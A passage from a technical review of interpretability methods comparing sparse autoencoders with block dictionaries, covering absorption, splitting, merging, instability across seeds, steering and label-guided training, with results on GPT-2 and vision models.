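The absorption score somewhat favours blocks, because it counts a six-dimensional block as one unit but each SAE atom separately. Another test, on the first letters of words, scored individual coefficients for every dictionary. The blocks still did better at the same settings, with 11.3 per cent absorption against 21.7 per cent for the best SAE. But with 60 active coefficients instead of 120, BatchTopK had less absorption than the blocks (9.1 against 10.7 per cent), and in a dictionary half the size, TopK had less at both 60 and 120. The blocks' advantage on concept families was more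 consistent. Member prediction is a fairer comparison because blocks and SAEs use the same number of coefficients. Allowing 24 coefficients instead of 6 halved the gap, which suggests that the SAEs contain much of the missing information in other atoms.

Reducing the block width from 6 to 2 raised family absorption from 23.9 to 43.4 per cent, almost to the level of the best SAE. Since the number of active coefficients stayed at 120, the number of active blocks also tripled from 20 to 60, so the change is not due to width alone. In the smaller dictionary of 12,288 atoms, Dalili and Mahdavi tried four widths:

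| Block width | Family absorption, 120 active coefficients | Family absorption, 240 active coefficients | Member prediction from up to 24 coefficients, 120 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.4 per cent | 78.9 per cent | 92.4 per cent |
| 4 | 36.0 per cent | 57.4 per cent | 95.7 per cent |
| 6 | 25.5 per cent | 36.6 per cent | 95.7 per cent |
| 8 | 5.1 per cent | 50.5 per cent | 91.4 per cent |

Absorption fell as block width increased to 6, but going from 6 to 8 lowered it further in one setting and raised it in the other. Member prediction hardly changed with width. Narrow blocks therefore keep most of the information about which member is present but spread it over more units, so any single unit is a less reliable sign of the family.

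### Unstable dictionaries

A ring has no natural starting point, so two SAEs could tile it equally well with atoms at different angles. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this explains why SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds often learn different atoms. An earlier study of Llama 3 8B found that two such SAEs shared only about 30 per cent of their atoms.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 with different seeds. They counted an atom as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had an atom with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, an atom recurred in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs, but some recurred in almost none. These unstable atoms differed between SAEs but together occupied much the same subspace, as the tiling explanation predicts.

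But the subspace is far too large to be one manifold. Its effective rank was about 60 per cent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or more than 450. Removing the unstable atoms barely affected reconstruction or next-token prediction, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable atoms as stable ones. Many unstable atoms responded to fragments of words, which explanations mentioned for 39 per cent of unstable atoms and 11 per cent of stable ones. The results support the idea that different seeds lead to different axes within a shared space, but not the idea that curved concepts are the main cause of the difference.

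Tiling should produce closely spaced atoms, and these are more stable than isolated ones. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026), the average similarity of an atom to its ten nearest neighbours was the best single predictor of whether it recurred in other SAEs trained on Pythia-70M. The matching rule could partly explain this. If four atoms are evenly spaced on a flat ring, every direction on the ring is within 45 degrees of an atom, a similarity of at least 0.71, so two SAEs with differently rotated tilings would count as agreeing.

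But Lim and colleagues also found that the activity of matched atoms had a median correlation of 0.90, with the highest agreement in the most crowded regions, so the atoms usually cover the same inputs. Concepts with a few distinct values, such as weekdays, might behave this way because every SAE can place its atoms on the same seven clusters. A continuous variable such as temperature would leave more freedom in where to place them. Stability also depended on the number of active atoms. About 64 per cent of atoms were stable with 64 active, 56 per cent with 128 and 3 per cent with 256, although in the last case most atoms never fired.

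### Steering with a single atom

Bhalla and colleagues expect steering with one atom of a tiled manifold to push the activation off the manifold. For example, if a point lies on a ring of radius 1 and the atom is a unit vector at right angles to it, turning the point by 60 degrees requires adding 1.73 times the atom. The point then lies 2 units from the centre. If the ring is flat and the feature's strength varies, the model may treat the result as a stronger version of the new value. On a curve with higher harmonics, the new point will generally not match any value at any strength.

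The experiments so far steer along straight lines between average activations and don't test single atoms. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a contrast like the one Wurgaft and colleagues found for weekdays. It uses activations that form a curve as the mean of a distribution changes from 300 to 700. Steering in a straight line produced predictions far from the target distribution, while steering along the curve kept them much closer to it. Steering with a single atom also follows a straight line, so it should have the same problem, but a small step may stay close enough to the curve to work.

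### Regrouping the atoms afterwards

Tiling can preserve a manifold's geometry. Bhalla and colleagues argue that if an SAE reconstructs activations accurately, its coefficients must still contain the manifold's shape, however many atoms that shape is spread over. They compared SAEs of different types and found that the atoms' directions matched poorly, but for inputs from a single manifold, the coefficients from different SAEs arranged the points in very similar ways. On this view, analysts should interpret groups of atoms, which methods such as Ising grouping can find after training.

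Jerpelea and Ananthram compared an SAE to blocks on synthetic data and also tried two ways of regrouping the SAE's atoms by activity. The scores are the average share of a feature's variance that the matching atom, group or block reconstructs.

| Method | Independent features | Features that tend to occur together |
|---|---|---|
| Single SAE atoms | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Atoms regrouped with ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
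| Atoms regrouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Blocks of width 3 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

For independent features, the better method closed 71 per cent of the gap between single atoms and blocks. When features tended to occur together, it closed 56 per cent and ValuePCA closed only 12 per cent. Features that occur together can mislead grouping by activity, because atoms for two separate features can be active together as often as atoms for a single feature. Partial correlation is less vulnerable because it first removes the correlation that other atoms explain.

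The score of 0.36 for single atoms probably overstates the harm done by curvature, because half the features are straight. If a straight segment is centred at the origin, an atom with a non-negative coefficient can reproduce only one half of it, which limits its score to 0.5. Some of the advantage of regrouping may therefore come from joining the two halves of straight features. Jerpelea and Ananthram also tried regrouping the atoms of SAEs trained on real vision models, including with Ising-style couplings, but "without great success".

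### Splitting among blocks

Blocks reduce splitting but do not eliminate it. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained the same block dictionary with ten different seeds. It had twice as many blocks as features, and every block was wide enough for any feature. Each segment, sphere, helix and torus almost always ended up in a single block. Other features, including some Swiss rolls, were in one block with some seeds and split across two with others. Every feature fitted in a single block with at least one seed. Halving or doubling the number of blocks did not prevent splitting. Raising the number of active blocks from four to eight, when only four features were present, split every feature.

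The two halves of a split feature tend to be nearly perpendicular subspaces rather than neighbouring patches, so each block captures some of the feature's directions across its whole range. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. Both blocks began to respond to the feature at about the same time, and their subspaces briefly became more alike before moving apart. They suggest that both blocks first learn the feature's strongest directions, and that each then learns only from the inputs that activate it, which reinforces the differences between them. Once the two cover different directions, there is no gradient pressure to remove either, but Jerpelea and Ananthram say they don't fully understand the process.

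The proposed remedy, Tournament Top-K, changes how the dictionary selects blocks. For each activation, it goes through the blocks from the largest norm to the smallest. It accepts a block only if its subspace overlaps by at most 0.1 with that of each block already accepted, on a scale based on the directions the blocks use. Otherwise, it skips the block and records a win for the accepted one. It stops once it has accepted k blocks.

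Two blocks that share a feature can then no longer be active together, so each has to learn to reconstruct the whole feature alone, and their overlap rises. When the overlap passes 0.5, the block with more wins keeps the feature and permanently excludes the other. The lower threshold is not enough to identify splits, because only about a third of the pairs it flags are real splits. The other pairs separate naturally and stop competing. The contests start after about 16 passes through the data, so that the blocks have time to specialise first.

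Tournament Top-K raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77 to 90 per cent on the synthetic data in which features tend to occur together. Jerpelea and Ananthram do not report testing it on a real model, although they found that most features in the vision models DINOv3 and CLIP were split across several blocks. A language model may store far more features than this synthetic dataset contains, so blocks for different features could overlap by more than 0.1. Tournament Top-K might then suppress one of two features that are both present.

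## What happens when a feature gets too many dimensions

When a block has more dimensions than its feature needs, training can fill the extra directions with other features or with noise. Training penalizes the dictionary very little for merging, which means putting several unrelated features in one block, but the resulting block has no single meaning. Plots of such a block can also show shapes that don't belong to any feature.

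### Why training merges features

A block dictionary limits how many blocks are active, but not how many coordinates each active block uses. Suppose three features are each a single direction, at right angles to one another. If each has its own block, every feature present uses up one of the k blocks allowed to be active. A single block of width 3 could represent all three exactly while using up at most one of the k. Training to minimize reconstruction error therefore does little to keep the features in separate blocks.

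Jerpelea and Ananthram found this merging in their synthetic data, where a single block of width 3 sometimes explained up to three straight-line features. Their standard dictionary has twice as many blocks as features, so a shortage of blocks did not cause it. Merging can also bring little benefit. If the four features in each activation are drawn independently from 128, then when one feature is present, any particular other feature is also present only 2.4 per cent of the time. They do not report how often merging occurred.

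Tests for splitting do not detect merging and may even give merged blocks higher scores. A block that holds weekdays, months and seasons is active for all three families, so it scores well on absorption for each. The member-prediction test of Dalili and Mahdavi accepts a block for a family if it is active on at least half of the family's examples and has a precision of at least 0.2. This means that up to four-fifths of the test tokens that activate the block may lie outside the family.

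### One block for two models

Merging is especially misleading when researchers compare two models. A crosscoder for this purpose computes one set of coefficients from the activations of models A and B together, then reconstructs each model's activation with a separate decoder. A unit that both decoders use appears to represent a concept the models share.

Jerpelea and Ananthram built a block crosscoder and tested it on synthetic data with 64 shared features, 32 only in A and 32 only in B. It often placed an A-only feature and a B-only feature in the same block. For example, a straight line from A could use the block's first coordinate and a circle from B the other two, with each decoder using only the coordinates for its own feature. Two features can share a block this way whenever their dimensions add up to no more than the block width. An ordinary crosscoder has only one coefficient per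 unit, so two features could share a unit only if they always occurred together at the same strength.

Their remedy is to divide the blocks in advance into a shared pool, an A-only pool and a B-only pool, and prevent each model's decoder from using the other model's pool. This made collisions much rarer on the synthetic data. They can still occur in the shared pool, because nothing forces both decoders to use the same coordinates of a shared block.

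### The calendar block in GPT-2

It is harder to tell whether a block has merged several features in a language model, where nobody knows the true features. Dalili and Mahdavi describe a block of width 6 in GPT-2, Group 1473, that responds to days, months, years and seasons. They found it by ranking blocks by how well their norms separated temporal words from other words in simple prompts, then checked it on web text. When they applied PCA to the block's coordinates, the four categories occupied distinct regions.

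The block may hold a single calendar feature whose value is a position in time. The distinct regions are consistent with this, since different values of any feature lie in different places. But the search procedure favoured blocks that respond to every kind of temporal word, so Group 1473 may not be typical.

The block may instead merge several features related to time. Engels and colleagues found separate rings for days, months and twentieth-century years in the same layer of GPT-2, and three flat rings in perpendicular planes would span exactly six dimensions. Their evidence is not decisive either, because clustering atoms can split a single feature into pieces.

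The mixture test of Engels and colleagues, which looks for parts that never occur together, could decide between these readings. Their test for independent parts could not, because a token that names a weekday does not name a month, so the parts depend on each other under both readings. If the block is a merger, weekdays and months will vary along different directions. Some directions will have the same value for all weekdays but different values for different months, and others will show the reverse. If the block holds one calendar feature, weekdays and months should vary along shared directions.

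The published mixture index would need adapting because it handles only two dimensions. In six dimensions, a flat slice can pass through the centres of any six clusters, so a narrow band could contain the six most common words regardless of what the block represents. Comparing whole categories avoids this problem. The analyst could subtract each category's mean, then count how many directions weekdays span, how many months span and how many they span together. Counts of 2, 2 and 4 would indicate a merger, while 2, 2 and 2 would indicate a shared plane.

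The answer could also lie between the two readings. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every feature is a single direction and predict that large enough SAEs recover both broad features and the narrower ones within them. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms on two text-embedding models. For three hierarchies, including geography and species, recovery at every level was best at one of the two largest sizes. By analogy, Group 1473 might contain one direction for time expressions in general and several more for particular kinds.

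On either reading, the block probably leaves out some of what GPT-2 represents about time. Dalili and Mahdavi needed 14 principal components to capture 90 per cent of the variance in the model's activations on temporal prompts, although some of that variance comes from the surrounding words.

### Axes and labels inside a block

A block's axes are arbitrary, so an analyst cannot label them one at a time, as one can with SAE atoms. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that they often rely on manual inspection instead.

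Fel and colleagues choose axes with PCA, which resolves the ambiguity only when the variances differ. On the three-harmonic curve, PCA can find the plane of each harmonic, but the two axes within each plane remain arbitrary. The problem is worse in a merged block, where two unrelated features may have equal variance along perpendicular directions. PCA may then return axes halfway between those directions, and each axis will respond to both features. The separability index searches over rotations for the pair of axes that share the least information, and the same search could recover the original directions if the features are independent.

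Standardising a block's coordinates before applying PCA can make the result depend on the block's arbitrary axes. Dalili and Mahdavi did this for the plot of Group 1473, giving each coordinate the same variance. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 9 and 1. Standardising makes the variances equal, so PCA finds no preferred direction. If the block had learned axes turned by 45 degrees, the same points would have a correlation of 0.8, and PCA on the standardised coordinates would assign 90 per cent of the variance to one direction. Applying PCA to the block's contributions, as Fel and colleagues do, avoids this dependence.

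Blocks are also hard to label, because one phrase has to cover every value in the block. The five passages of web text that activated Group 1473 most strongly all centre on a weekday, so an analyst who read only those would miss the months, years and seasons. Another GPT-2 block has three clusters, for sports, championships and awards. An automated method labelled it "titles and awards related to sports and competitions", which omits the cluster of names of sports, such as football and hockey.

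### Shapes that belong to no feature

Extra dimensions make it easier to find a ring among features that have no circular structure. Suppose a block holds six unrelated features, each a single direction, which are equally strong and never occur together. Their points form six clusters, all the same distance from one another. For any order of the six clusters, there is a plane onto which they project as a regular hexagon in that order. An analyst who searches through many planes, or fits one using labels, can therefore find a perfect ring even though the features are unrelated.

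Dalili and Mahdavi used labels to draw a ring of months in Group 1473. They averaged the block's coordinates for each month and fitted the linear projection that brought these averages closest to evenly spaced points on a circle in calendar order. If the n averages were placed at random in a block of width w, such a fit would still reproduce, on average, about w/(n − 1) of the variance of any target shape. For twelve months, this is 55 per cent with a width of 6 but only 18 per cent with a width of 2. For seven weekdays and a width of 6, it is 100 per cent, so the fit would always show a perfect ring. The seasons on the plot add no further evidence, because Dalili and Mahdavi computed each season's position by averaging those of its months.

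A comparison with shuffled labels would show how much of the ring is due to chance. The analyst would randomly assign the month names to the averages many times, refit the projection each time and check whether the true order fits better than the shuffled ones. A stricter test would fit the projection to eleven months and use it to predict the position of the twelfth.

The noise test that Fel and colleagues applied to the curve block in InceptionV1 is another safeguard, but it is weaker when a feature has few values. They used 1,800 orientations, so the noise was spread over 900 harmonics and contributed almost nothing to each. Twelve months allow only six harmonics, and noise would put about 18 per cent of its variance into each of the first five. An analyst studying months would have to average over many contexts to reduce the noise to a small level before interpreting the higher harmonics.

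Comparisons with noise do not detect mergers, because merged features have real structure. To check for a merger, the analyst could combine the contributions of two clearly unrelated blocks, such as one for months and one for computer code, and run the same analysis on the combination. If the combination also produces a smooth shape, the shape in the original block is weak evidence for a single feature.

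### Measured costs at width 6

In Dalili and Mahdavi's GPT-2 comparison, blocks of width 6 did worse than all three SAEs on two measures. The blocks preserved 98.7 per cent of next-token prediction, against 99.6 or 99.7 per cent for the SAEs, so they lost three to four times as much. Written explanations of the blocks were 83.2 per cent accurate, against 86.3 to 88.4 per cent for the SAEs.

Excess width alone cannot explain the loss in next-token prediction, because the shared budget of 120 coefficients also limited SASA to 20 active blocks. In a dictionary half the size, Dalili and Mahdavi varied both the width and the number of coefficients. Their results can be rearranged to compare widths at the same number of active blocks:

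| Active blocks | Width 2 | Width 4 | Width 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 96.8 per cent | 97.6 per cent | 98.4 per cent |
| 30 | 98.2 per cent | 98.8 per cent | 99.3 per cent |

Wider blocks preserve predictions better when the number of active blocks is fixed, but they also use more coefficients. When the number of coefficients is fixed at 120 instead, the score falls from 99.0 per cent at width 2 to 98.5 at width 6, because a width-6 block uses six coefficients even for a feature that needs one. A TopK SAE of the same size scored 99.5, half a point above width 2 and one point above width 6.

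The methods also differed in training. SASA used normalised activations, learning-rate warmup and a rank penalty, while the SAEs used unnormalised activations and no warmup. In a less closely matched comparison on Mistral 7B, SASA preserved predictions slightly better than a published SAE (95.1 against 94.1 per cent), despite having half as many atoms and using fewer coefficients.

The lower accuracy of the explanations is also hard to attribute to excess width, because a one-sentence explanation may fail to cover several related values even when a block exactly fits its feature. Separating this effect from merging would require explanation scores at several widths, but Dalili and Mahdavi report them only for width 6.

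### How wide blocks crowd the activation space

Widening the blocks also reduces how many can be active at once without overlapping. Fel and colleagues point out that the subspaces of k active blocks of width b can stay separate only if kb is no larger than the dimension of the activation space. GPT-2's activation space has 768 dimensions. Twenty active blocks of width 6 need only 120 of them, but 25 active blocks of width 32 would need 800, so their subspaces would have to overlap.

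Interference becomes a problem before that limit. Suppose 20 features of length 1 are active in 768 dimensions and point in unrelated directions. A block whose own feature is absent picks up part of their squared norm, in proportion to its width. If each block projects the activation onto its subspace, the norm from interference will typically be about 0.4 at width 6 and 0.9 at width 32. Among 4,096 blocks, the largest such norm would be about 0.8 at width 6 and 1.3 at width 32. A block whose feature is present would have a norm of about 1.1 at width 6 and 1.3 at width 32. Selecting blocks by norm would therefore often choose the wrong ones at width 32, although a trained encoder might suppress some of the interference.

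Blocks of width 6 do not appear to cause serious crowding in GPT-2. Dalili and Mahdavi took the 500 most active blocks of one dictionary and, for each pair, measured the largest cosine between a direction in one block's subspace and a direction in the other's. The median was 0.13, about the same as for random five-dimensional subspaces, and only 0.16 per cent of pairs exceeded 0.5.

### Guiding blocks with labels

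A dictionary can be trained with labels that show which things belong together. In *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, Chang and Krutsylo (2026) tested this on the vision model DINOv3, using photographs in which annotators had outlined objects from 75 categories. They initialized one block per category with the main directions of the activations on that category's objects. During training, for each object, they rewarded a chosen block for reconstructing the difference between the object and its surroundings, and for being active where the object is. Once trained, the dictionary can be used without the outlines.

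To measure how mixed the blocks were, they took the six images that activated each block most strongly and split them into three pairs. An AI model, which was not told which method had produced the block, judged whether the marked regions in each pair shared a specific meaning, such as an object type or material. They tested 75 blocks from each of four methods. One method, SLiCS, learns a separate group of atoms for every labelled category. Another added the same two rewards to ordinary blocks, without the guided starting point or the automatic adjustment of the rewards' weights.

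| Method | Coherent pairs, all categories guided | Coherent pairs, half guided |
|---|---|---|
| Guided blocks | 93.4 per cent | 79.9 per cent |
| SLiCS | 83.4 per cent | No matched test |
| Ordinary blocks with the same rewards | 67.9 per cent | 72.8 per cent |
| Ordinary blocks without labels | 59.9 per cent | 60.4 per cent |

Guidance clearly reduced mixing when it covered all the categories. The evidence that it also helps blocks without a guided category is weak. If guidance had raised half the blocks to 93.4 per cent and left the others at 60.4, the average would have been 76.9, only three points below the measured 79.9. A dictionary of 75 blocks has to merge many things to describe ordinary photographs, so guidance might help less in a dictionary with thousands. Like the labels for Group 1473, the test relies on the strongest responses, so it could miss other features that activate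 a block more weakly.

Guidance also made reconstruction worse. With 4,096 blocks of width 12, it reduced the variance explained in the activations from 80.4 per cent for ordinary blocks to 76.9 per cent. Most of the loss came from the added rewards, since using the guided starting point alone gave 79.6 per cent.

Chang and Krutsylo did not test language models. Weekdays and months would be easy to label in text, but the choice of labels would partly determine the result. Separate labels would encourage separate blocks, while a single "calendar" label would encourage a block like Group 1473. Guidance can therefore produce tidier blocks, but their tidiness is not evidence of whether the model represents one feature or several.
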